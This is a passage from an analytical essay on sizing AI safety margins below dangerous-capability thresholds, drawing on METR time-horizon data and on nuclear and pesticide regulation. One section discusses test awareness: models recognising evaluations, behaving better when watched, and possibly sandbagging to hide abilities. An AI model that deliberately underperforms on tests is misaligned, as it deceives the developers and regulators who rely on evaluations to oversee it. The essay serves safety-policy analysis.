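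METR already publishes ranges of this kind. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes. That figure looks very exact, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was about eleven times the lower. In a January note on the method's limitations, one of the researchers at METR (2026) stressed that time horizon is not precise and that the error bars are meant seriously. A week later, METR (2026) used more tasks to revise the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The new estimate was well within the old interval. But the revision also lowered the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower end of 4.0.

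A range can give false precision too, if readers assume it covers every source of error. METR's intervals reflect chance differences between tasks and between attempts, but treat the time humans need for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times and found that the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error in those times could matter much more. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is why the sample entry above lists what its range covers. (Errors that nobody has thought of raise a further problem, which a wider range only partly solves.)

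### How an allowance sized from data goes out of date

The allowance for capability growth has the most data behind it, but METR's time horizon estimates show how quickly such data can become outdated. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of task the best models complete half the time, called their 50% time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

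Something that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(6/d) in six months. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of about 1.8, and 3.6 months gives about 3.2. The table applies several of METR's estimates to an invented threshold of 40 hours, with six months until the next full test and an allowance only for growth.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert level |
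|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 1.8 | 22 hours |
| January 2026, old tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 2.2 | 19 hours |
| January 2026, new tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 15 hours |
| January 2026, new tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 | 10 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 13 hours |

A model with a time horizon of 16 hours would pass under the March 2025 estimate. If its successors improved at the November 2026 rate, they would reach about 51 hours by the next test, well past the threshold. The developer could have documented the original allowance and calculated it carefully and correctly from the best evidence available, and still have set it far too low.

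Faster progress explains at most part of the difference between the estimates. The January 2026 estimates came out together, and they range from 2.2 to 4.2 because they use different tasks and starting years. METR thinks its new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which produced a faster trend. A developer that picked one row and reported only the range around it would therefore understate its uncertainty, because the range should also include the spread across defensible methods.

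The estimated rate of growth is nevertheless more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because a mistake that affects all the models equally leaves the trend unchanged. The same mistake would still matter when a developer compares its model with a fixed threshold. If every measured horizon were too short by a factor of 2.3, a model with a reported horizon of 12 hours would have a true horizon of about 28 hours.

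The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer with a threshold of many hours would do better to use growth measured on models already past the 30-minute mark.

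Test sets can have too few long tasks to measure long time horizons reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take a human eight hours or more had measured human times. Kinniment and colleagues have since used harder tasks, on which the best public models reach up to 27 hours. A developer would still have to extrapolate near a 40-hour threshold.

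There is also disagreement about whether a trend on well-defined test tasks applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates from METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. If these findings hold up, a developer may need a smaller growth allowance for a threshold about messy research projects than for one about self-contained tasks with clear answers, such as breaking into a particular program.

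Other evidence points to faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A developer that had set a growth allowance of 3 points from the earlier period would now need about 6 points (range 4 to 9), if growth in its test scores sped up in proportion.

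Judgement can sometimes correct a trend before the data catch up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, although the data could not yet confirm it, and raised the forecast to 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the January forecast already looked much too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast and within its range, although the different tasks make this a rough comparison.

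## Do named allowances hide what nobody listed?

People who read a list of possible causes, even experts, tend to give too little weight to causes missing from it. A table of allowances could therefore lead a developer, or the board that approves its margin, to overlook a source of error that has no row. But naming sources also tends to raise people's estimate of the total, so splitting a margin into allowances can make it larger or smaller, depending on which sources the list includes and how finely it divides them.

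### The car that would not start

In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the effect of omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, with more specific causes under each. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six main branches and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems".

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group of students saw the full tree and two groups saw versions with three branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start came from each branch. All of them were warned in the instructions that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility. The table gives the average answers as percentages.

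| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "Other" if it had absorbed the removed branches | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

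With the first pruned tree, the share given to "other" should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by only 6. With the second, it should have risen by 53 points, but it rose by 15. The students gave most of the removed branches' share to the branches they could still see.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% under "other", while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%. However, the two groups of mechanics had just 13 and 16 people.

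These participants divided a fixed total, whereas a developer can make its margin any size. In a second study, which is closer to the developer's problem, people who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely overall to fail to start. If developers react the same way, an incomplete list of allowances will make the whole margin too small.

### Naming the parts usually raises the total

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains why a list has this effect. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula:

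P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here A is the hypothesis a person is judging, B is the alternative, and s is support, the strength of the evidence the person sees for each. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the possibilities can remind people of something they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to it.

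Suppose an expert estimates how likely a model is to gain more than 10 points after its test. The support is 2 for a gain that large and 8 for a smaller one or none, so the probability is 20%. If the developer then asks separately about better harnesses, fine-tuning and cheaper computing, and each has a support of 1, the total support for a large gain rises to 3 and its probability to 27% (3 out of 11). If the developer instead lists reasons to expect no large gain, and this raises the support for that side from 8 to 10, the probability falls to 17% (2 out of 12). A manager who wants to release a model could therefore lower the estimate without adding evidence, by asking experts to go through the reasons for confidence one at a time.

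The same formula gives a rough measure of how much the students neglected the missing branches. If support for the visible branches stayed the same, the students gave causes they had to imagine under "other" about 19% of the support they gave those causes when the tree named them. The figure is the same for both pruned trees. For the mechanics, it is about 35%.

In one experiment by Koehler and colleagues, 115 people learned of one course a student had taken, then judged the probability that the student was majoring in each of four subjects. The student had to be majoring in exactly one of the four, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. For all but seven participants, they added up to more. The excess was larger when the course was typical of all four subjects, which suggests that evidence for every possibility raises all the estimates. News of rapid AI progress might affect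 a safety margin in the same way, by leading an expert to increase every allowance.

Koehler and colleagues also cite studies in which the judgements of physicians and options traders totalled more than 100%. *Medicine in words and numbers* found the same for three descriptions of patients, and the excess grew when researchers replaced a general category with a list of specific diagnoses. Naming parts can also raise estimates of quantities, as it did for carbon dioxide emissions in a study about travel in *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026).

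There is disagreement about whether the higher total is a correction or a mistake. If naming a source reminds an expert of a real danger, the larger margin is probably better. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation in which nobody remembers anything new. People think of a small number of cases, N, and pull their estimate towards 50% because the sample is small. The strength of the pull is α, and the judged probability becomes:

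(N × P + α) / (N + 2α)

Each extra part adds more upward bias, so the estimates for M parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, by (M − 1) × α / (N + 2α). If a person thinks of 18 cases and α is 1, every extra part adds 5 percentage points, and the total for four parts is 15 points too high. Allowances in test points have no natural middle at 50%, but something similar could happen if experts are reluctant to write 0 beside a named source and put 1 or 2 instead.

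The effect is not universal. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the parts sometimes added up to more than the whole and sometimes to less. A developer can't assume that a split margin is always on the cautious side.

### Where the list is cut

Estimates also depend on how a list groups its items, even if nothing is missing. In *Fault trees*, people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Fox and Clemen (2005) studied this tendency, called partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They think people typically start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

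Suppose a developer has fixed its margin at 20 points, and an expert believes that elicitation shortfall deserves 30% of it, or 6 points. Suppose also that the expert's answer falls halfway between this belief and an equal share for each row. With four rows, an equal share is 25%, so elicitation shortfall gets 27.5%, or 5.5 points. If the developer splits that row into prompts, tools and fine-tuning, elicitation has three of the six rows. Their equal share is 50%, so elicitation now gets 40%, or 8 points. The other three sources lose 2.5 points in total, although there is no new evidence about them.

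If the total is not fixed, splitting a row is more likely to increase the margin. An expert who tends to allow about 4 points for any unfamiliar source will produce a margin of about 16 with four rows and 24 with six.

Partition dependence probably does not explain all of the neglect in the car experiments. The students also seem not to have thought of some causes. Dividing the total equally among the categories would put 57% on four of the seven categories in the full tree and 25% on "other" in a pruned tree, a difference of 32 percentage points. The students' answers differed by 33 points for the first pruned tree and 38 for the second. Equal division could hardly account for these differences even if the students had relied on nothing else, and their unequal answers show that they did use other knowledge.

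A recent replication found that partition dependence is real but less consistent than the early studies suggested. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four experiments from 2003 with 603 people in the United States. One question was whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week. This wording suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. Most of the original effects appeared again but were weaker. The effect was not consistently supported in one of the questions, or in the experiment where people chose between two options and could win a real reward.

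The 2026 study of travel found a similar gap between estimates and choices, since naming the components had no direct effect on whether people switched to a different form of travel. This offers limited reassurance about a decomposed margin, because a traveller can ignore an inflated estimate. If a developer subtracts its allowances from the threshold by a fixed rule, any distortion in the estimates changes the alert level.

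### Error bars that were too narrow

Physicists face a similar problem when they measure constants of nature. They can list the known sources of error and state an uncertainty, and later experiments show whether it was large enough. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with more accurate later ones, and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small.

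The speed of light is one of the constants they studied. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his error was roughly four times the stated uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues show the same problem in estimates of the electron's mass from the 1950s and 1960s, where the error bars did not contain the true value.

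An error that affects every reading in a laboratory does not show up as variation between the readings. Youden noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the error either had calculated. Laboratories often calculated that error from repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions, so they missed errors that affected every reading, just as a bootstrap misses a fault in an AI test.

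Particle physicists have responded by demanding a very large margin. They generally take a discovery seriously only if, without a real effect, such a result would be less likely than a normally distributed measurement falling more than five standard deviations from its mean. They adopted this threshold after many apparent discoveries failed to hold up, rather than deriving it from a list of errors.

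This record shows that a careful list of errors can be badly incomplete, but not that an overall judgement would have done better. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set a range that should have a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. They also describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. Because the engineers were judging the same embankment, one unexpected factor could explain all seven misses, but the result gives no reason to think experts avoid overconfidence when they make an overall judgement.

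A developer could allow for unlisted sources of error by widening its ranges. In the invented example with a threshold of 80 and a correlation of 0.5, the expected parts of the allowances add up to 10 points and the combined spread is 9.5. If the true spread is twice as large, the margin should be 29 points instead of 19.5, which lowers the alert level from 60.5 to 51. But a wider spread still covers only errors of roughly the size the developer had in mind, and an unlisted source may cause a much larger one.

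### Models that recognise a test

The first numerical margins did not cover test awareness, for example, which is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. The two figures in Anthropic's 2023 policy covered capability growth and known post-training techniques. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability evaluation might deliberately do badly or refuse to try, in which case its score would understate what it can do. Researchers had discussed for years whether AI systems might behave differently when watched, but they had little evidence from real models.

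In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers repeatedly found models that wrote, in the reasoning before their answers, that they were probably being tested. Some behaved better when they thought they were being tested. The evidence that models hide dangerous abilities is weaker. Models have performed poorly on purpose mostly in experiments that gave them a reason to, such as a warning that developers would remove an ability if the model scored high on it. Nobody knows how many points a developer should add to account for this.

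The source arguably falls under elicitation shortfall, and the EU Code's list has a similarly broad entry for testers who draw out too little of a model's ability. But a named allowance does not help if the data used to set it miss the problem. Suppose a model could score 75 but recognises the test and scores 55. The developer tries three more harnesses, but the model holds back each time, so the score rises by only 2 points. The developer concludes that the elicitation shortfall is small and may even reduce the allowance, when the real gap is 20 points. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks might bring out more of its ability, but extra prompts and tools would not.

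Test awareness could also make several allowances wrong at once. If newer models recognise tests more often than older ones and hold back, their scores will rise more slowly than their abilities, and the developer will set its allowance for capability growth too low as well. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables systems that should be independent. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. A developer that combined its allowances as if their errors were unrelated would set too small a margin for errors that share a cause.

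### Would an overall judgement have covered it?

A holistic margin might have covered test awareness by luck. If a developer had chosen 20 points out of general caution when the sources it could name justified only 16, it would have had 4 points left for anything else. An expert with a vague worry about the tests can also widen a holistic margin without explaining or quantifying the worry.

An overall judgement is also quicker to revise once somebody notices the problem. An expert who reads in a model's reasoning that this looks like a test can immediately trust all the results less, while a developer with a table of allowances has to add a row, estimate its size and reconsider how the errors are related. Under a precautionary rule like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI have used, doubt about whether the tests work can be enough reason to act.

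Until someone notices an unlisted problem, an overall judgement can fail in the same way as a table of allowances. The small gain from extra harnesses would mislead an expert who sets the whole margin just as much as one who sets a single allowance. Support theory also gives a reason to expect an undivided estimate to be too low, because "everything that could go wrong" is a description with no named parts. A reserve for unlisted problems could be too low for much the same reason if the developer sizes it by feel.

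Supporters of splitting can reply that an unexplained judgement also misses an unlisted source, and that outsiders can see the gap in a published list. If a company publishes four allowances and none covers models that recognise tests, a researcher who has studied the problem can point this out, whereas a margin published only as "20 points" doesn't show whether the company considered it. A holistic margin with a detailed written argument would also allow this criticism, so the reply is strongest against a number published without explanation.

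The history of nuclear safety offers some support for the reply. The Reactor Safety Study, published in the United States in 1975, estimated the probability that a reactor core would melt. A review committee concluded in 1978 that the study's error bands were certainly too narrow, though it could not say by how much. Its reasons included inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty from one step of the calculation to the next. The committee could not have found the last two faults if the study had given only its final figure.

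The car experiments make the reply less convincing in one respect. The participants were reading a fault tree that somebody else had written, as a regulator or a board member would, and most of them failed to allow for what was missing. A published table may therefore reassure many readers even if it is incomplete. But only one reader needs to find a gap and tell the others. If 30 specialists each independently had a 5% chance of noticing a missing source, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one of them noticed it. The chance would be lower if they had all learned the subject from the same papers and tended to miss the same things.

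## Are separate allowances easier to bargain down?

Separate allowances are probably easier to bargain down, because each one gives people who want a smaller margin a specific figure to challenge. US nuclear and pesticide regulators have reduced named allowances in this way, although some of those reductions followed better evidence, and the regulators sometimes raised allowances. Undivided margins can also shrink, and outsiders are less likely to notice. All of this evidence comes from outside AI.

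### How the bargaining works

Each extra point in a named allowance makes more models trigger safeguards or delays. A manager can ask the team that set the allowance to reconsider it, and somebody can repeat or improve the experiments behind it. A manager who objects to 6 points for elicitation shortfall can pay for another month of tests and come back with a lower figure, whereas one who finds an overall 22-point margin excessive has to argue with the board about caution in general.

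A developer has good reason to study an allowance that looks too large, since reducing it may let the company release a model sooner, but little commercial reason to study one that looks too small, since increasing it would likely delay the release. Revisions therefore tend to make allowances smaller.

The table uses the earlier example with a threshold of 80 points and simple addition, and cuts each allowance by a fifth.

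| Source | Original allowance | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 3 | 2.4 |
| Elicitation shortfall | 6 | 4.8 |
| Post-release enhancement | 8 | 6.4 |
| Capability growth | 5 | 4 |
| Total margin | 22 | 17.6 |
| Alert level | 58 | 62.4 |

No single cut is larger than 1.6 points, so each might seem too small to argue about, but together they let a model that scores 62 pass. That score was 4 points above the old alert level. A second round of the same cuts would raise the alert level to 65.9.

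The total margin can end up too small even if everyone is honest and every revision is correct. Suppose the four allowances are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer studies only the ones that are too large and corrects them perfectly. Only the underestimates remain, so the total margin is about 3.2 points too small on average. An auditor who checked each revision would find nothing wrong with it, because the bias comes from the choice of which allowances to study.

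A reduction is justified if the developer has learned from a study that a source of error is smaller than it thought, and would have raised the allowance had the study found a larger error. If the allowance shrinks because it is burdensome, or because nothing has gone wrong yet, the margin is eroding. Many real cases involve both.

### The 2% allowance for reactor power

The owner of a US nuclear plant must show that the plant's emergency cooling system could cope if the reactor lost its normal cooling water. Most owners do this with a set of cautious assumptions that regulators adopted in 1974. One assumption was that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident began. The extra 2% allowed for errors in measuring power, which operators calculate partly from the flow of water into the steam system.

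The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let a plant owner assume a lower power, though never less than 100%, if it demonstrated a smaller measurement error. Caldon, a manufacturer, had developed a more accurate ultrasonic flow meter, and one owner had already obtained an exemption by using it. An NRC advisory committee noted that the new rule responded to requests from plant owners. Four utilities, the industry's trade body and Caldon all commented in support of the proposal.

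Owners typically used the difference to raise output, by less than 2% of licensed power according to the NRC. For example, a hypothetical plant might be licensed for 1,000 megawatts of heat, and its engineers might have shown that the cooling system works at 1,020. If a new meter is accurate to within 0.6%, the owner can apply to run at about 1,014 megawatts, because adding 0.6% to that figure gives 1,020.

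Whether safety fell depends on how it is measured. If the meter is as accurate as its maker claims, the true power is no more likely than before to exceed 1,020 megawatts, because the owner now knows the power more precisely. But the reactor normally runs at 1.4% higher power than before. The NRC estimated that each extra 1% adds about 15°F to the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel in such an accident, so the expected peak rises by about 21°F. The NRC accepted increases of this size because other assumptions in the calculation overstated the temperature by hundreds of degrees. The trade body argued that a smaller chance of exceeding the analysed power necessarily made a plant safer, but the NRC did not accept this, because an owner might also raise output.

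The NRC had a good argument that the effect was small, but less evidence about what the 2% was originally for. The old rule said the allowance covered "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests there were others. The NRC searched records from the 1970s and found no explanation for the choice of 2%. It concluded that the figure had covered only measurement error, and removed the words "such uncertainties as". It had asked the public whether the allowance should cover anything else, but the trade body and Caldon did not identify anything.

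If the 2% had also served as a reserve, owners who used the new rule gave up that reserve without showing that they no longer needed it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by labelling some of its general caution "measurement error", then measuring the error more precisely and cutting the whole allowance.

The rule also required evidence only from owners who wanted a smaller allowance. Suppose half of all plants have a measurement error of 1% and the other half have an error of 3%. If the first group reduces its allowance to 1% and the second keeps the standard 2%, the average allowance falls to 1.5%, although the average error is still 2%. The NRC required owners to act, for example by lowering power, if they discovered an error larger than they had assumed, but owners who kept the 2% allowance did not have to show what their error was.

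One of the new meters, Crossflow, later proved less accurate than its maker had claimed. The NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, a staff note from about June 2007, records that Crossflow had caused six plants to run above their licensed power. The agency's reviews of the meters had not dealt adequately with how water flows through the pipes. In March 2005, the owner of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had applied to use Crossflow to claim a smaller allowance. The plant was already using the meter, and six months later it had to reduce power because Crossflow had let the reactor run at too high a power.

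The staff considered this a "limited safety concern", which fits the small temperature changes involved. Still, a plant that had kept the full 2% allowance had more room for such an error than one that had used most of it to increase output.

Caldon had warned the NRC in February 2000 that meters of this type might not support a significant reduction in the 2% margin. Caldon sold a competing meter, so it had a commercial reason to argue that a competitor's allowance would be too small. The NRC approved Crossflow the following month. Its staff concluded in January 2003 that the meter had caused excess power at two plants in Illinois, but they were still disputing the findings internally in mid-2007. By then they had decided to approve no more requests that relied on Crossflow until its problems were resolved.

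The NRC also restored an allowance it had reduced. In January 2004, it approved a 1.6% increase in power at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the supplier then told the owner that the meter might be too inaccurate, and the NRC returned the plant to its old limit in May, before the owner had used the new one. The 102% assumption is still the default in the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, the continuously updated online text of the regulation.

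### The tenfold factor for children

Pesticide regulators commonly start with a dose that caused no observed harm in animals, then divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added a further tenfold factor for infants and children. The Environmental Protection Agency may use a different factor only if reliable data show that it would be safe for infants and children. If a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight caused no observed harm in animals, the daily limit is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram without the children's factor and 0.01 with it.

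Several sources count how often EPA kept the extra factor. The first row of the table comes from *Children and Pesticides*, published in 2000 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The second row uses EPA data that the GAO published in 2013. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, reviewed 59 later assessments, including drafts, and gave separate results for organophosphates, a class of insecticides that can impair the nervous system.

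| Decisions | No extra factor | Threefold | Tenfold or more | Share at tenfold or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 105 pesticides, to March 2000 | 56 | 23 | 26 | 25% |
| 412 pesticides, 1996 to 2012 (3 had other factors) | 251 | 57 | 101 | 25% |
| Short-term exposure in food, 31 other pesticides, 2011 to 2019 | 27 | 2 | 2 | 6% |
| Long-term exposure in food, 41 other pesticides, 2011 to 2019 | 36 | 2 | 3 | 7% |
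| 12 organophosphates, 2015 to 2018 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 92% |

EPA therefore kept the full factor in about a quarter of its decisions up to 2012. Naidenko, of the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, argues that the agency has missed an opportunity to protect children. But these figures do not show that anyone bargained the factor down. In most cases, EPA was assessing a pesticide under the Act for the first time, and the Act required it to consider the data. EPA told the GAO that it removes the factor if the data are complete and the pesticide either shows no particular harm to the young or has a well-defined dose at which such harm appears.

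In 19 of the first 105 decisions, however, EPA managers chose a higher factor than the agency's internal review committee had recommended, to account for other uncertainties. EPA also became more cautious about organophosphates. By March 2000, it had applied no extra factor to 15 of the 39 it had considered, but in 2015 it decided to keep the tenfold factor for the whole class. These cases are evidence that revisions don't always lower the factor.

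The closest parallel to a decomposed margin is EPA's treatment of pyrethroids, a large family of insecticides. EPA's *Re-Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* (2019) divides the tenfold factor into two parts of about three each, since 3.16 times 3.16 is 10. One part covers differences in how children's and adults' bodies absorb and clear a chemical. The other covers differences in how strongly the chemical acts once it reaches its target. EPA removed the second part in 2011, which left a factor of three. In 2019, it concluded that it could remove the first part too, which would leave no extra factor.

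If EPA had not divided the factor, it would have had to defend cutting it from ten to one in a single decision. Dividing it let EPA remove each part using evidence about that part alone, as a critic of separate allowances would expect. But careful scientists might have done the same, because the two parts require different experiments.

The evidence for the second reduction came from a research group that pyrethroid manufacturers had formed in 2011, after EPA asked for studies on children's sensitivity. The group built computer models of how much of each chemical reaches the blood. For five of the pyrethroids, the predictions for rats were generally within a factor of two of the measurements. The extra factor for children, calculated from the human versions of those models, was between 0.66 and 1.16, so EPA set it at 1. An outside panel had reviewed the first models in 2018 and called for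 significant changes to the documentation, which the group then revised.

The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, objected that EPA had relied on studies and a model from companies that sell pyrethroids. It pointed out that the change would let children under six be exposed to three times as much as before. EPA says in its *Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethrins and Pyrethroids* that there is strong scientific evidence that children are no more sensitive than adults.

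Outside experts examined the work, and the manufacturers' funding does not make the result wrong. But no company had a similar reason to pay for research that might have shown the factor should stay at ten.

EPA also decided that several of the group's laboratory studies were too weak to use. One had found no difference in sensitivity for most of the chemicals it tested, while another had found young rats more sensitive than adults to a pyrethroid called deltamethrin. Without good new data, the second part of the factor stayed at 1, the value EPA had already reduced it to based on earlier laboratory work. Under the Act's original default, a lack of good data would have been a reason to keep the factor. Once a regulator has accepted a reduction, people who want to reverse it may have to supply the evidence.

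The case for a reduction was weaker for chlorpyrifos, the only organophosphate in Naidenko's review without the tenfold factor. EPA applied the factor in 2016 but reduced it to 1 in 2017, citing an unpublished study by Dow AgroSciences, which made the product. The study found that similar doses inhibited an enzyme in young and adult rats (0.8 and 1.0 milligrams per kilogram a day). EPA considered the study well designed, but it had kept the tenfold factor for organophosphates because it was uncertain how they affect the developing brain, and an enzyme test does not settle that. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it reduced its allowance for elicitation shortfall because repeated runs of the same test gave consistent scores.

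### Undivided margins shrink too

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

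The physicist Richard Feynman criticised this reasoning in his appendix to the report of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

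The officials reached their conclusion by treating damage as proof of how much margin was left, and they did not have to reduce a written allowance to do so. An AI developer with an undivided margin of 20 points could make the same mistake. Suppose outside testers raise a released model's score by 7 points. The developer might conclude that its margin was nearly three times as large as necessary. But if it had expected them to raise the score by at most 6 points, the result is a warning that its own tests were too weak. A table with a 6-point allowance for elicitation shortfall would make the overrun obvious.

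The O-ring case shows that people can lose a safety margin without bargaining over named allowances. Anthropic, for example, had a single buffer when it dropped its sixfold figure and doubled the maximum time between tests. The O-ring case does not prove that separate allowances would have prevented the accident, since officials could have used the same argument about one allowance in a table.

A margin can also shrink while every named part of it stays the same. In 2019, EPA proposed a new limit for the herbicide metolachlor based on a 1981 study of rats instead of a 1989 study of dogs. Naidenko points out that this raised the dose considered harmless from 9.7 to 26 milligrams per kilogram a day, and the exposure limit by a factor of 2.7. The children's factor stayed at 1, so a reader who checked only that factor would have seen no change. An AI developer could similarly weaken its margin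 by switching to a test on which models score lower, while keeping the threshold at 80 and all four allowances in the table the same.

Nobody appears to have measured whether split margins shrink faster than undivided ones. The available records probably overstate the difference, because a regulator that changes a named allowance usually documents the change, while people who gradually become more relaxed about an undivided margin may leave no record.

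### Rules that resist one-way revision

The nuclear and pesticide cases suggest several rules that an AI developer could adopt, but none has been tested on an AI safety margin.

- Review every allowance on a fixed schedule, and put as much effort into finding reasons to raise it as into finding reasons to lower it. In the example with random errors, studying all four allowances would remove the average shortfall of 3.2 points.
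- Agree on the method before seeing the results. EPA had scientific advisers review the plan for the pyrethroid research in 2010, before the manufacturers carried out most of it. A developer could also state in advance which results would make it raise an allowance.
- Publish the reasons for each change, and for each increase that the developer considered and rejected. In 2011, a US appeals court held that EPA had not explained why it used less than the tenfold factor for some assessments of one pesticide. The GAO reports that EPA kept the lower factor, but admitted to using "a form of short-hand that hid rather than elucidated its reasoning". Publishing reasons may therefore improve the explanation without changing the decision.
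- Give somebody the job of arguing for larger allowances. EPA's children's health office took no part in any of the 412 decisions up to 2012. It learned only from an outsider that the agency was considering removing the factor for chlorpyrifos in 2011. A developer could also pay outside testers a bonus for showing that an allowance is too small, which would give them a motive like Caldon's.
- Do not let a surplus in one place excuse a shortfall in another. The nuclear industry's trade body suggested that owners with large measurement errors could rely on other cautious assumptions to make up the difference. The NRC refused to let them apply its standard method in this "piecemeal" way and told them to use a full analysis of all the uncertainties instead.
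- Restore the old allowance when the evidence for a smaller one no longer applies. If a plant's new flow meter stops working, the owner has to use the larger error of its backup instruments and may have to lower power. A developer that justified a small elicitation allowance with a particular harness should likewise raise it if that harness works badly with the next model.
- Have the board approve the new total after any change, even a small one, perhaps with a floor that the total cannot go below. The developer should also apply reductions only to models it has not yet tested. In the first example, the model that scored 62 would then still face the original alert level of 58, and nobody could cut the allowances just to let it pass.

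## Can outsiders check and compare margins better when they are split?

Outsiders can check a split margin more closely than an undivided one if they can see the data behind each allowance and test the model themselves. Comparing margins between developers is harder, because two equal allowances mean the same thing only if the developers use similar thresholds and tests and put in similar effort. Regulators of water pollution and toxic chemicals have dealt with both problems for decades.

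### What an auditor can do with each kind of margin

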